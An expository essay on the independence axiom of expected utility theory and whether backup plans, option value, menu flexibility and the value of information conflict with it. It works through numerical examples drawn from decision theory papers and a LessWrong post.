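# Backup plans, option value and the independence axiom of expected utility theory

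## What the independence axiom says, and why backup plans seem to conflict with it

The independence axiom is part of expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when she does not know how her choices will turn out. The axiom requires that her preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed, at the same odds, with the same third gamble. Some critics think this rules out the sensible habit of giving something up to keep a second chance.

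A woman looking for a flat has found a decent one that she can rent today. She has also applied for a much better one, which she thinks she has a one-half chance of getting, and she will hear on Friday. The first landlord offers to hold the decent flat until then for a small fee, and she pays it. She won't need the decent flat if she gets the better one, but otherwise the fee ensures that she has somewhere to live. Few people would call her irrational. Yet the decent flat now matters to her because she might not get the better one, and the independence axiom looks like a rule against letting one possible outcome affect how she judges another. The axiom may therefore seem to forbid what she does, or fail to make sense of it.

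### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

In decision theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory, starts from a definition of this kind. If the flat-hunter would resent a wasted fee, then "she gets the better flat" describes only part of an outcome, and "she gets the better flat after paying a fee for nothing" is closer to a full description. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* teaches readers to check outcomes in this way before they accept any apparent counterexample to expected utility theory. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a one-in-two chance of the better flat and otherwise a friend's sofa. The prizes in a lottery may themselves be lotteries.

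Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, as the agent judges it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) proposed to derive these numbers from preferences between lotteries. If we give the better flat a utility of 10 and the sofa a utility of 0, we can find the utility of the decent flat by asking the flat-hunter to compare getting it for certain with a lottery between the better flat and the sofa. We raise the chance of the better flat until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 60%, the decent flat lies six tenths of the way up the scale and has a utility of 6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the differences are meaningful. For her, the difference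 between the sofa and the decent flat is larger than the difference between the decent flat and the better flat.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

If the flat-hunter turns down the decent flat and waits for Friday with no backup, she faces a lottery worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The decent flat is worth 6, so she should take it.

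### The axiom and what it does

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a theorem to argue for valuing a lottery by this sum. In its modern form, the theorem starts from four conditions on preference.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
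- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: her preference between A and B stays the same when she faces a mixture of A with C and a mixture of B with C, at the same odds.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Theorists usually also assume the reduction of compound lotteries, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as a fifth axiom. Under reduction, a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery that results from multiplying out the probabilities. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, argues that an agent who cares when she learns the result because she likes suspense violates reduction but can still satisfy a form of independence. The distinction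 between reduction and independence matters for backup plans because they always unfold in stages.

Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as good as B", and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence is then the requirement that, for all lotteries A, B and C and every p above 0 and up to 1,

A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

The restriction to p above zero is necessary because at p = 0 both mixtures are C, so the right-hand side holds trivially and the agent would have to be indifferent between everything. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of the axiom. The one above is the most straightforward, but the standard proof needs only a weaker version, in which a strict preference for A over B carries over to the mixtures whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

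A coin flip illustrates the intuitive case for independence. Suppose the agent gets C if the coin lands tails, and her choice of A or B if it lands heads. Milk can improve tea because a person drinks them together, but the agent never gets both A and C. So it is hard to see how C could make A any better or worse compared with B.

Independence is also mathematically the most important axiom in the theorem, because it makes preferences linear in probability. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call linearity the centrepiece of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. For example, the flat-hunter finds the decent flat exactly as good as a 60% chance of the better flat and a 40% chance of the sofa. If each of these is mixed at even odds with the sofa, independence implies that the two mixtures are also equally good. The first mixture is a 50% chance of the decent flat and otherwise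 the sofa. The second is a 30% chance of the better flat and otherwise the sofa, so its expected utility is 3. A 50% chance of the decent flat is therefore also worth 3, half the decent flat's utility of 6. By the same reasoning, a 25% chance is worth 1.5. Every percentage point adds 0.06, whether it takes her from 0% to 1% or from 99% to certainty.

Many people do not treat probabilities like this. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she risks ending up with nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair mixed with $0, with p at two thirds. If the utility of $0 is zero, her first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half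 that of $3 million, and her second requires it to be less than half, so no utility function can represent both preferences.

### Savage's version

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities in a lottery are given, as in roulette. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) wanted a theory for agents who have only their own beliefs to rely on. In his framework, an agent chooses between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. Under his counterpart to independence, the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect which act is better. The table shows four acts whose outcomes depend on whether some event E happens.

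| Act | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent who finds g at least as good as f must find g′ at least as good as f′. Z may be much worse than W, but both acts in a pair share the same one, so only the difference between X and Y should count.

The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle are logically distinct, though writers often treat them as one, which is harmless for most purposes. Faria shows the difference with a case that can be put in terms of a fair coin. One bet pays a book on heads and a bottle of wine on tails. Another pays flowers on heads and the same book on tails. As lotteries, both give a half chance of the book, so independence requires the agent to rank them as she ranks wine and flowers, and to keep that ranking if a hat replaces the book in both. But the sure-thing principle compares the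 bets as acts, and it does not apply here because they never give the same result in the same state. Savage therefore needs his other axioms to reach the same conclusion.

### Plans, menus and fallbacks

So far the agent has made a single choice and then waited for the result. The flat-hunter chooses more than once, and a decision tree is the usual way to picture her problem. The tree has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, and chance points, where events outside her control determine the branch. Her tree begins with a choice point, where she can take the decent flat, pay for the hold, or wait without one. If she pays or waits, she comes next to a chance point, which is Friday's news, and then to another choice point.

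Her menu is the set of options open to her at that later point. If the news is bad, her menu contains the decent flat and the sofa if she has paid for the hold, but only the sofa if she has not. The decent flat is a fallback, an option she can take up after the first attempt has failed.

The four axioms rank lotteries, and a tree with later choice points is not yet a lottery. To turn it into one, the flat-hunter has to work out what she would choose at each later point. With the hold, she would take the better flat if she could get it and the decent one otherwise. Ignoring the fee, that plan is a lottery worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Her best plan without the hold is to take the decent flat today, which is worth 6. The difference of 2 is the option value of the hold, which is how much better her plan is because a later choice stays open. She should pay any fee that lowers her utility by less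 than 2.

With the hold, she does better to wait for the better flat than to take the decent one today (8 against 6), but without it she does better to take the decent one (6 against 5). Her willingness to gamble on the better flat therefore depends on what she gets if the gamble fails, and the independence axiom can seem to forbid this.

The axiom applies only when the third lottery, C, appears in both mixtures with the same probability, a condition that the common gloss "ignore the other branch" leaves out. When she has no hold, only waiting can lead to the sofa, which it does half the time. Her two preferences therefore don't violate the axiom, and both follow from utilities of 10, 6 and 0. A real conflict would require a case where both options have the same fallback and its presence alone reverses her choice.

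### Unused alternatives

The apparent conflict also comes from confusing the independence axiom with a principle that has a similar name. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or option-set independence, adding an option to a menu should not change how the agent ranks the options already there. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers a flat in the north of the city to one in the south, but switches to the south after hearing of a third flat, in the east, that she does not want. She has violated option-set independence, even though her choice involved no probabilities. The independence axiom concerns what might happen in another branch of a lottery, not which unchosen options are on the menu.

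An agent can violate the independence axiom even if unused alternatives never affect her preferences. Gustafsson's gambler might rank her four lotteries in this order, from best to worst: $1 million for certain, a one-in-two chance of $3 million, a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This ranking violates the axiom, although she keeps to it whatever else anyone offers her.

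The confusion is easy to find in online discussion. Max Harms, who writes on AI safety, had described von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a result about preferences that are not sensitive to unused alternatives. A reader objected that the independence axiom concerns lotteries with a part in common, and Harms agreed and withdrew the phrase. He fairly added that the theorem does assume an agent ranks A against B the same way whether or not C is available. That assumption comes from the idea of a single preference ranking, not from the independence axiom. Under kilobug's forum post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, a commenter referred to the other balls in an urn as "so-called irrelevant alternatives", although the balls were possible results of a draw, not options anyone could choose.

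The slip matters for backup plans because a fallback often goes unused. If Friday goes well, the flat-hunter moves into the better flat and never uses the decent one. If rationality required her to disregard alternatives she does not take up, her fee would seem wasted. But when she pays it, the decent flat is one of the two possible outcomes of the lottery she is choosing, with a probability of one half. An option has zero option value only if she would not take it up in any branch, and expected utility theory gives her no reason to pay for such an option.

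### Three answers

With the mix-up out of the way, there remains a disagreement about how well the axiom copes with second chances.

One answer is that expected utility theory already allows for options. It assigns utility to complete outcomes, so an option's value comes from the outcomes it lets the agent reach, and flexibility doesn't need to be counted separately. In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) turned the objection against those who reject independence. He argued that any agent who violates the axiom will avoid information in some choice situation, and an option is of little use to an agent who avoids the information she needs to decide whether to use it.

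Other critics accept this for choices that resolve at once but reject it when the agent must plan before learning the outcome. In his post, kilobug prefers a trip to Ecuador to a laptop, and a laptop to a trip to Iceland. By independence, he should prefer an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop to an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. But he prefers the second gamble because it guarantees a trip, so he can ask for days off, buy a backpack and start the passport paperwork in advance. Several readers replied that he had described the outcomes in too little detail, because a trip after weeks of uncertainty is a different outcome from a trip he could prepare for.

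The most radical answer is that the axiom is wrong even for fully described outcomes, because how much risk an agent should take in one branch of a gamble depends on what the other branches offer. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that if C is a large safety net, the agent can take more risk in the remaining branch, and if C is negligible she should be more careful, so her preference between A and B should depend on C. Here the fallback is the same under both options, unlike in the flat-hunter's story. The essay treats the choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953 as rational on the same grounds. Defenders of the axiom reply with money pumps, which are series of choices, known in advance, in which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free. The essay answers that an agent who sticks to her original plan cannot be exploited in this way.

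## The view that expected utility already gives options their value

The orthodox answer to the critics is that an agent who maximises expected utility already gives her options their full value, as long as she works out what she would do with them.

### The value of a menu

The argument starts from a formula. An agent picks a menu now, later learns which state of the world she is in, and then takes the best item for that state. If p(s) is the probability of state s and u(x, s) is the utility of item x in that state, the menu M is worth

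V(M) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where the maximum is over all the items x in M.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, discuss a diner who must settle months ahead which menu she will choose from. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she will want a light meal or a heavy one on the night, and that her utilities are these:

| Dish | She wants a light meal | She wants a heavy meal |
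|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 |
| Steak | 6 | 8 |
| Soup | 5 | 3 |

A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 to her, and so is one that serves only steak. A restaurant that serves both is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, because she will order fish in one mood and steak in the other. If it serves soup as well, it is still worth 9, since she would never order the soup.

In general, adding an item to a menu cannot lower the best utility available in any state, so it cannot lower the average of those best utilities. It raises the average if the new item is better than everything else on the menu in some state with positive probability.

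The formula counts only what the agent ends up with, so it is right only if having the option does no harm. Keeping the option must be free, or the outcomes must include the cost of storage, like the flat-hunter's fee. The agent must also be able to trust herself to take the item she now thinks best for each state. A dieter who expects to give in to the cake may prefer a restaurant without any. And other people must not treat her differently because she has the option. A shop assistant who is allowed to cut prices may face harder bargaining than one who isn't. Dekel and colleagues mention temptation and strategy as reasons for preferring a smaller menu, and add that a long menu can be hard work to read.

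### A fallback that reverses a ranking

The formula explains why a fallback can make the bolder of two plans the better one. Gamble A wins a prize worth 10 with probability 0.9, and gamble B wins a prize worth 16 with probability 0.5. If losing is worth nothing, A is worth 9 and B is worth 8, so the agent should choose A. Now suppose that she can fall back on something worth 8 if she loses. Then

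A with the fallback = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8

B with the fallback = 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 8 = 12

and she should choose B. The reason is that B fails more often, so she gets more use out of the fallback. The ranking changes as soon as the fallback is worth more than 2.5.

The axiom requires the fallback to have the same probability under both gambles, but here its probability is 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B. Her reversal is therefore not the violation that the critics describe, even though the same fallback is available after both gambles and its presence alone changes her choice.

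We can even use the axiom to derive the reversal. With the fallback in place, both gambles give at least a 0.1 chance of it, and independence lets us ignore that shared 0.1 chance. A then gives 10 for certain, while B gives a five-in-nine chance of 16 and a four-in-nine chance of the fallback. B is better because this combination is worth about 12.4. Without the fallback, the shared 0.1 chance is a chance of nothing, and we can ignore it too. A again gives 10 for certain, but B now gives a five-in-nine chance of 16 and otherwise nothing, which is worth about 8.9, so A is better. These are different comparisons, so the axiom does not require the same gamble to be better in both.

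The fallback has an option value of 3, because her best plan is worth 12 with it and 9 without it. The fallback raises the value of gamble B by 4, but she would not have chosen B without it.

### Where the safety net is

The fallback above is a safety net in the ordinary sense because it protects the agent after a failure. People also use "safety net" for money she would get in a separate branch, and for money she has whatever happens. The independence axiom treats these cases very differently.

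Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of her money, in thousands of dollars. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so she is risk-averse. She can have 40 for sure or take an even chance of 100 or nothing. The table gives the expected utility of each option with no safety net and with 1,000 waiting for her in one of two places.

| Where the 1,000 is | 40 for sure | Even chance of 100 or nothing | Better option |
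|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6.32 | 5.00 | 40 for sure |
| In a separate branch, with probability one half | 18.97 | 18.31 | 40 for sure |
| Under every outcome | 32.25 | 32.39 | The gamble |

The second row is the case that the independence axiom covers. A coin lands before she gets any choice. If it lands heads, she receives 1,000 and never gets to choose. If it lands tails, she chooses between 40 and the gamble, with no other money. The 1,000 adds the same amount to both columns, so it cannot affect which is larger. The same would be true if heads paid a million or nothing.

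In the third row she already has the 1,000, so she is choosing between 1,040 for sure and an even chance of 1,100 or 1,000. The axiom doesn't apply across the two rankings because every outcome has changed, leaving them no common part. When she has nothing else, the gamble is worth as much to her as a sure 25. On top of 1,000 it is worth as much as a sure 49, because losing no longer leaves her poor. With this utility function, she gambles whenever she already has more than 22.5.

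Defenders of the axiom can therefore explain much of the appeal of the idea that a large safety net should make people bolder. The idea is true of savings and of a net that catches the agent after a failure. It is much less obvious for money in a separate branch, because that money isn't there to soften the loss if the coin lands tails. This explanation doesn't refute a critic who has the second row clearly in mind and still thinks the 1,000 should count, but it does mean she can't use stories about savings and backup jobs as evidence for her view.

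### Free information

Options are of little use to someone who has to choose before she learns anything new. If the diner had to order on the day she booked, a restaurant serving both fish and steak would be worth only 7 to her, the same as a restaurant serving one of them. The extra 2 comes from ordering after she knows her mood.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who follows Savage's theory always expects to do at least as well if she looks at free evidence before she acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem that prompted this result to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why we would prefer to base a bet on a horse on more evidence rather than less. His question arises because, if a probability merely expresses how far some body of evidence supports a hypothesis, a probability based on little evidence is as correct as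 one based on a lot.

Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of an observation, and let EU(A | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act A given result Eₖ. If the agent acts at once, she has to choose a single act for all the results. The best she can do is

max over A of Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ)

If she looks first, she can choose a different act for each result, and she can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max over A of EU(A | Eₖ)

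Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the first quantity is the maximum of an average and the second is an average of maxima, and that the first can never be greater. The two are equal only if the same act is best whatever the observation shows.

Suppose an agent can bet on Eclipse, gaining 10 if the horse wins and losing 10 if it does not. She thinks the champion jockey is as likely to ride as not, and she gives Eclipse a 70% chance of winning with him and a 10% chance without him. Eclipse's overall chance is therefore 40%, so the bet is worth −2 and she should decline it. If she can first find out for free whether the jockey is riding, she will bet when he is, which is worth 4, and decline when he is not, which is worth 0. Her prospects are then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so the information is worth 2 to her.

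The idea is much older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note, which appeared in print sixty years after his death as Ramsey (1990). Torsell finds a related argument in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's book contains another proof.

Schwarz collects several exceptions to Good's conclusion. For example, a reader who likes suspense would rather not learn who the murderer is before she chooses between a crime novel and a biography. The usual defence is that this information isn't free, because it would stop her from reading the novel in suspense, which she cares about.

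In a stranger case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. The agent can first read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect 90 cents. If she doesn't, she can expect the full dollar. Good's formula undervalues the uninformed choice because it values each box separately, and neither is certain to hold the dollar, even though the agent is certain that whichever box she takes will hold it. Schwarz assumes here that she rates acts by what they would cause.

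Other exceptions concern the agent's own reasoning. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain she will revise her probabilities correctly, by the standard rule of conditionalisation. An agent with real doubts about this can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability function.

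These cases are better seen as limits on what "free" can mean, and none of them depends on the independence axiom. The menu formula had a similar limit, since it required options to have no side effects. In ordinary cases, the axiom guarantees that agents have no reason to refuse free information, while agents who violate it may refuse information that is free in every sense.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

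An agent who expects to learn more may have a reason to delay a step that she can't undo. Economists worked this out in 1974 for the development of wild land, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. They called the benefit of waiting quasi-option value or option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

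Take a planner who has to decide about a valley over two periods. She can develop it now, or preserve it now and decide again later, but she can never turn a developed valley back into a wild one. The benefits, in units of utility, are these:

| Use of the valley | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | 6 | 6 |
| Wild | 5 | 10 or 0, equally likely |

Developing now is worth 12. If the planner has to fix the whole plan today, the best alternative is to preserve the valley for one period and develop it in the next, since 6 is more than the average of 10 and 0. That plan is worth 5 + 6 = 11, so she should develop now.

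Now suppose she will learn before the second period what the wild valley is worth. If it is worth 10, she will keep it, and if it is worth 0, she will develop it. Preserving it now is then worth 5 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 13, so she should wait. The quasi-option value is 2, the amount that the prospect of learning adds to the value of preserving.

The OECD notes that this reason for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the planner could restore a developed valley for free, she would do best to develop it now, collect 6, and choose again with the new information, for a total of 14. If she learned nothing in the meantime, preserving would be worth 11 again.

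The case for delay also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it comes with time, whatever the planner does with the land. If she could learn only by building something, she would learn nothing by leaving the valley untouched, and the case for delay would fail.

Hanemann (1989) later showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that this option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision problem, which only sets a bound on it. In the example, information adds 2 to the value of preserving but is worth only 1 overall, because it raises the value of the planner's best plan from 12 to 13. Hanemann adds that some of these conclusions must be modified when the planner can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none.

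The planner gets the figure of 13 from an ordinary expected-utility calculation that includes her later choice. She doesn't need to be averse to risk or fond of flexibility. If she added a further 2 for keeping her options open, she would count the same benefit twice. Quasi-option value corrects a different mistake, which is to calculate as if she had to make the later decision today.

People seem to understand this without doing the algebra. *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect* describes a test of Henry's claim that an expected-utility maximiser who expects more information will make a less irreversible commitment today. The subjects made a portfolio choice and then an investment choice, and they responded to the promise of information as the theory predicts.

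### Options against events nobody listed

All of these calculations start from a list of states. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) shows what expected utility theory can and cannot do with such a list. It defines the brittleness of an action as the average gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the state that occurs. It then proves that the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected utility. The best possible payoff in each state is the same whatever the agent does, so she can shrink the average gap only by raising her own average payoff. Chávez and Shachter write that anyone who maximises expected utility gets this kind of flexibility "for free".

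But plans also fail because of things nobody thought of. Chávez and Shachter imagine someone who has to take missionaries across a river whose banks are full of cannibals. He prepares for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, but then the boat springs a leak. Because his original list of states didn't include a leak, no calculation over that list would have given any value to bringing a bucket.

Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, report the view that decision analysis automatically includes flexibility, and object that this is true only if the model is complete. As a rough remedy, they suggest widening the spread of payoffs in the model to see which plan holds up best. For the agents they consider, this has the same effect as making them more risk-averse. They admit that the assumptions behind the remedy are hard to justify, especially the one that unknown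 dangers lie in the same places as known ones.

Expected utility theory therefore gives the right value only to the options and events that the agent has put into her model. A person who keeps spare cash "just in case" may be responding sensibly to events she has not modeled, and she cannot use the formula for V(M) to work out how much to keep. The problem is a gap in her knowledge rather than a conflict with the independence axiom, since an agent who rejected the axiom would have the same gap.

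### Starting from preferences

Some researchers start with an agent's preferences over menus, rather than with states and utilities, and ask when she behaves as if she had used the formula to value each menu. The economist David Kreps proved the first result of this kind in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered agents who find a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

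A diner who is sure that she will want fish finds a menu with fish and steak exactly as good as a menu with only fish. A diner who strictly prefers the longer menu both to fish alone and to steak alone behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Kreps showed that, under weak conditions, we can represent such a diner as valuing a menu by adding up the utility of its best option in each of a set of states, where each state is a possible future taste.

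But many different sets of tastes fit the same preferences. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an agent who faces three dishes and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. She might have three possible tastes, each with one favourite dish and indifference between the other two, or three that each rank all the dishes strictly. Both sets produce the same ranking of menus, so we can't infer from her choices which tastes she has in mind.

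Dekel and colleagues solved this by letting the items on a menu be lotteries. Suppose a menu contains the first dish and an even chance of the second or the third, and we offer to add an even chance of the first or the second. If the agent has a clear favourite in each state and is indifferent between the other two dishes, the new lottery is never better than what is already on the menu, which is worth 5 with or without it. If she ranks all the dishes strictly, the new lottery is best under one of her possible tastes, and adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. So whether she values the extra lottery shows which account of her preferences is right, provided her later preferences obey expected utility theory.

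If menus contain lotteries, we can also state an independence axiom for menus. The even-odds mixture of menus M and N is the menu of all even-odds lotteries between an item from M and an item from N. Independence requires that if the agent prefers M to M′, she also prefers the mixture of M with N to the mixture of M′ with N, at the same odds and for any N.

The theorem relevant to the dispute about backup plans combines this axiom with monotonicity, which says that a larger menu is never worse. It applies to an agent whose ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous, and who doesn't rate all menus equally. Such an agent satisfies independence and monotonicity exactly when her ranking can be represented by a set of possible future tastes with positive weights. Each taste is an expected-utility ranking of lotteries, and the value of a menu is the weighted sum, across tastes, of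 the utility of its best option under each taste. This is the formula for V(M) with weights in place of probabilities.

The 2001 paper also covered preferences that are not monotonic, for which some weights in the additive formula may be negative. It wrongly stated that independence and the basic conditions were enough for the formula in this more general case. In a corrigendum under the same title, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) gave a counterexample and added a stronger continuity axiom, which limits how fast the value of a menu can change as its contents change. They also proved that the extra axiom is unnecessary when preferences are monotonic, so the result about flexibility still holds.

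### What the theorem settles and what it leaves open

The diner from the beginning of the section satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. She values fish alone at 7, steak alone at 7 and the two together at 9, so she strictly prefers to keep both. If we mix each of these menus at even odds with a menu of soup, which is worth 4, their values become 5.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The ranking is the same, as independence requires. This holds for any values, because in each state the best item on a mixed menu is the mixture of the best items on the original menus, so the value of the mixture is always the corresponding average. An agent can therefore satisfy the independence axiom on menus as well as on lotteries and still value options enough to pay for a longer menu.

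Independence does not require her to like options either. The assumption that options do no harm comes entirely from monotonicity. Without it, the additive formula can include states in which adding a better item makes the menu worse. For example, a dieter might value a menu by the health score of its healthiest dish minus the temptation score of its most tempting one. If salad scores 5 for health and 0 for temptation, and cake scores 2 on both, she values salad alone at 5 and salad with cake at 3. She would pay to have the cake taken away, and she still satisfies independence.

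The theorem shows only that an agent who values flexibility behaves as if she were uncertain about her tastes, not why she values it. Kreps's framework cannot distinguish someone who is uncertain from someone who simply enjoys having more to choose from, as a diner who always prefers the longer menu might. Dekel and colleagues hoped to cover people who know that their picture of the future is incomplete but can't say what is missing. They remain neutral on whether such people foresee the tastes in the formula or merely act as if they did.

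We also cannot infer the agent's probabilities from her preferences. If a state has a weight of ½ and fish has a utility of 10 in it, fish contributes 5 to the value of the menu. It would contribute the same with a weight of ¼ and a utility of 20. So we cannot tell whether she thinks she will probably want fish or thinks she will want it very much if she wants it at all. Dekel and colleagues suggest that we could separate probability from utility if there were something, such as money, that she valued equally in every state, but they leave the details to later work.

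An agent might also keep her options open because she expects news about the world, even if she is certain of her tastes. This is closer to the flat-hunter's position. Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, model this motive. Their agent ranks combinations of a menu and the information she will have when she chooses from it. If she values a flexible menu as though she will know whether some event has happened, but would gain nothing from a promise to tell her, we can infer that she expects to find out anyway. Under their axioms, which include a version of the sure-thing principle, we can infer from her preferences exactly what relevant information she expects to receive. So a principle close to independence is also compatible with preferring flexibility for this reason.

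Dekel and colleagues argue in two steps that a rational agent should satisfy independence on menus. First, suppose the diner gets menu M if a coin lands heads and menu N if it lands tails. Replacing M with M′ changes only what happens on heads, so her preference between M and M′ should determine whether she prefers the replacement, as in the usual argument for independence. The second step treats this coin flip between menus as equivalent to the mixed menu, where she chooses first and the coin lands afterwards. If her later preferences obey independence, she will make the same choice from M in either order and end up with the same lottery.

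That equivalence holds only for an agent who does not care when the coin lands, as Dekel and colleagues say in a footnote. This restriction matters because a person who has to prepare for the result may care a great deal about the timing.

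## The view that independence fails when plans must be made before the news arrives

Someone who must prepare for a result before hearing it will base her preparations on the odds. If the odds change, the best preparation may change too, and so may the value of each prize. Some critics conclude that the independence axiom fails for most of the choices people face. In 2013, kilobug made this case in *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking. He argues that information has value, so uncertainty makes an option less valuable, and that this loss does not grow in proportion to the uncertainty. Mixing the same third prize into two options may therefore make one much harder to plan for than the other, and reverse a preference between them.

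### The trips and the laptop

kilobug gives no utilities for the laptop and the trips to Ecuador and Iceland, so the ones below are only illustrative. Suppose a traveller has been promised a prize, and her employer wants requests for leave by a fixed deadline. A trip is worth little to her without leave, and a laptop is worth less if she has used up her leave and bought a backpack for nothing.

| Prize | Leave booked | Leave not booked |
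|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 10 | 2 |
| Laptop | 6 | 9 |
| Iceland | 8 | 2 |

If she knows which prize she is getting, she books leave for a trip but not for the laptop. The prizes are then worth 10, 9 and 8, which matches kilobug's ranking. Now suppose there are two lotteries, both drawn after the deadline. One gives even odds of the laptop or Ecuador, and the other gives even odds of Iceland or Ecuador.

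| Lottery | Value if she books | Value if she doesn't | Best with a late draw | Best with an early draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador or the laptop | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Ecuador or Iceland | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

If the draw is late, she books in both cases and prefers the lottery that includes Iceland, by 9 to 8. Yet she preferred the laptop to Iceland, also by 9 to 8, when either prize was certain. These preferences violate the independence axiom if we apply it to the prizes alone.

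If the draw comes before the deadline, she can wait for the result and book only if she wins a trip. The laptop lottery is then worth 9.5 and the Iceland lottery is still worth 9, so she prefers the laptop lottery, as she did originally. The option to book after the draw adds 1.5 to the value of the laptop lottery and nothing to that of the Iceland lottery, where she would book anyway.

Each lottery in the example depends on one toss of a fair coin, so she is equally uncertain in both cases about which prize she will get. The uncertainty makes her worse off only when the two results require different preparations. So kilobug is imprecise when he writes that he has much less information about his future if the laptop is one of the prizes.

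### The passport and the driving licence

kilobug later gave a numerical case of his own. A reader had imagined a grandmother who will toss a coin to decide which of two grandchildren to take around the world, and a grandchild who spends $100 on a passport application in case she wins. kilobug adds a second possible present, a driving licence. He values the trip at $2,000 and the licence at $1,850, and only the trip needs paperwork. For certain, the trip is worth $1,900 after the fee, so he prefers it. But if he has only a half chance of either present and must pay for the passport first, the trip is worth ½ × 2,000 − 100 = $900 and the licence is worth $925.

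The third prize here is nothing. The reversal comes from the fee, which stays at $100 however small his chance of winning the trip. With a chance p of winning, he compares 2,000p − 100 with 1,850p, and the trip is better only if p is above two thirds. If he could apply for the passport after the toss, he would pay the fee only half the time. The gamble on the trip would then be worth $950, and he would prefer it again.

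### Why the value of a lottery bends

Economists call the traveller's ranking of prize lotteries an induced preference, because it results from choosing the best preparatory action for each lottery. If L(x) is the probability of prize x in lottery L, and u(x, a) is the utility of that prize after preparation a, then L is worth

V(L) = max over a of Σₓ L(x) × u(x, a)

The maximum is outside the sum here, whereas it was inside in the menu formula. The diner could choose her dish after she knew her mood, but here a single preparation has to serve for every prize.

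For any fixed preparation, the value of a lottery is linear in the probabilities, just as expected utility theory requires. But the best preparation changes with the lottery, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. For any lotteries L and M,

V(pL + (1−p)M) ≤ pV(L) + (1−p)V(M).

A mixture of L and M is never worth more than the average of its parts. If the mixture yields L, the preparation that was best for the mixture does no better than the best one for L alone, and the same is true of M. The mixture is worth exactly the average when a single preparation is best for both L and M.

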